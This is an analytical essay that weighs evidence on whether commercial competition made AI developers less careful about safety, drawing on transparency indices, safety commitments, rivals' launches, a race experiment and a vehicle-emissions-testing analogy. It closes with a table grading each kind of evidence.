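The transparency index is not clear evidence of a decline, because its scoring changed between editions. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) warns that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%. The earlier rise was also partly artificial, because in 2024 companies could for the first time earn points by submitting information they had never published.

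Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that a company's transparency depends mostly on how much it prioritizes transparency, not on industry-wide pressures, because companies differ so widely. That inference is too strong. The differences show that companies have a choice, but a shared pressure could still make all of them less transparent, even if they started at different levels.

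The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, averaged 78 points. None of them is racing to build the most powerful models, which fits the idea that race pressure encourages secrecy. But they sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information from suppliers. Midjourney, which makes image generators and isn't racing for AGI either, tied with xAI for last place. Authors and publishers are also suing companies over their training data, which gives the companies a reason to hide it that is unrelated to speed.

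The companies that scored highest for keeping their promises face some of the fiercest competition in the industry, which is a further puzzle. Wang and colleagues used public evidence up to the end of 2024 to score 16 companies on the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The average was 53%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and Apple came last with 13%. OpenAI came first with 83%, but a year later it was second to last among the six companies that the transparency index had followed since 2023. A company can publish enough to satisfy its promises and still be secretive about much else. Wang and colleagues also gave points only for actions with adequate public evidence, so a company that did the work in private got no credit for it.

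At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories that it identifies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the other twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. Counting broken promises would therefore favour companies that promised nothing definite.

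### Did conduct change after a rival's launch?

A rival's launch is the nearest thing to a natural experiment, because it suddenly increases the pressure on other developers. If competition reduces caution, those developers should test their models for less time in the following weeks. Checking this properly would require the start and end dates of testing for dozens of models at several companies, and few of those dates are public.

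Without such a study, we have to rely on a handful of cases. Google loosened its reviews after ChatGPT appeared, and Altman promised earlier releases after R1 appeared. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI set its newest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic's AI had solved it. That shows how closely the companies watch each other, but trying to solve a mathematical problem first is not a lapse in safety. The "code red" that OpenAI declared after Gemini 3's release disrupted its other products but, as far as outsiders know, not its safety tests.

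Developers have also held models back despite competition. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra six days after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 while its rivals were hurrying. Of all these cases, only Google's in 2023 clearly shows a company lowering a safety standard because of a particular launch.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers more control but less realism. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raised that player's chance of a setback. The data did not support either of the two results the researchers had predicted in advance, that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that risk-averse players would choose safety more often. The clearest result came from a later analysis of 338 participants, in which an opponent's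 unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option next.

The evidence that falling behind has an effect is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI developer can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

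### Competition in vehicle inspection

People often compare AI with older industries to support the claim that competition erodes safety. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected AI companies to release products they knew to be harmful, as car and chemical companies had done. That is an opinion, but researchers have carefully tested the claim about competition in at least one industry.

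New York State requires regular vehicle emissions tests, which private garages carry out. A garage that passes a polluting car pleases the driver but breaks the law and makes the air dirtier for everyone else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages, comparing garages with many nearby competitors to those with few.

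Garages with more local competitors passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which may explain their leniency. New garages used leniency to break into the market. Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so differences between neighbourhoods may account for some of the effect. Still, the study covers thousands of businesses doing the same safety task under different amounts of competition, and the AI evidence has no equivalent.

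The closest parallel in AI is a chatbot's refusal to answer, since a refused user can try another chatbot within seconds, much as a driver can try another garage. The parallel is weaker for catastrophic risks, because an AI developer could lose its whole business in a disaster, while a garage loses nothing when the air gets dirtier. The state also limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways they could attract customers, whereas AI companies can cut their prices. The study compares more competition with less, but doesn't test whether garages became more lenient as their revenue grew.

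### Grading the evidence

The table's last column grades how much each kind of evidence should change a reader's view of whether commercial competition made developers less careful. A high grade requires sources that outsiders can check, a stated link to competition, and other explanations that leave much of the evidence unexplained.

| Evidence | Type of source | Does anyone involved name competition as the cause? | Best alternative | Weight |
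|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and spending | Legal filings, company statements, press reports | Yes, as a risk to investors | Belief in a prize for self-improving AI | Strong for the existence of pressure, weak for its effect on caution |
| Testing time | Anonymous staff, outside evaluators, a few dated documents | Clearly for Google in 2023, mostly by implication for OpenAI | Smaller, more frequent releases and automated tests | Moderate for a fall after 2022, weak for any fall since 2024 |
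| Written commitments | Public texts and companies' explanations | Yes, by Anthropic, and in OpenAI's and Google's clauses | Lack of regulation, and thresholds that are hard to measure | Fairly strong for competition, weak for revenue |
| Departures | First-hand statements by people who chose to speak | Yes, or product pressure, by seven of twelve | Personal plans, and less fear of speaking out | Weak to moderate |
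| Decisions to hold back | Company announcements, some of them checkable | Only as a cost of the decision | Accidents, security faults and unreliable products | Moderate, against the prediction |

The evidence that competition affected caution is graded highest for written commitments, because developers mention competition in the texts themselves. The grade falls short of an unqualified "strong" because a policy only partly shows how a developer behaves. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", which applies to loosened promises as well as strict ones.

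Companies' own assessments deserve less trust than their legal filings. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR criticized the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. In both this review and the one of the August report, METR found the company's public case weaker than it had looked, though nobody has shown that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose.

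These five kinds of evidence also overlap. Most of what is known about each comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the same few people appear repeatedly. Leike's complaint about computing power is evidence about both departures and spending on safety. Amodei is a source on hiring, revenue, delays and the race to the top, and if he is mistaken or self-serving about one of them, he may be about the others too. The agreement among the five is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent studies would be. There is also very little evidence about Google, whose AI work drew on the profits of an older business, or about xAI, which publishes the least.
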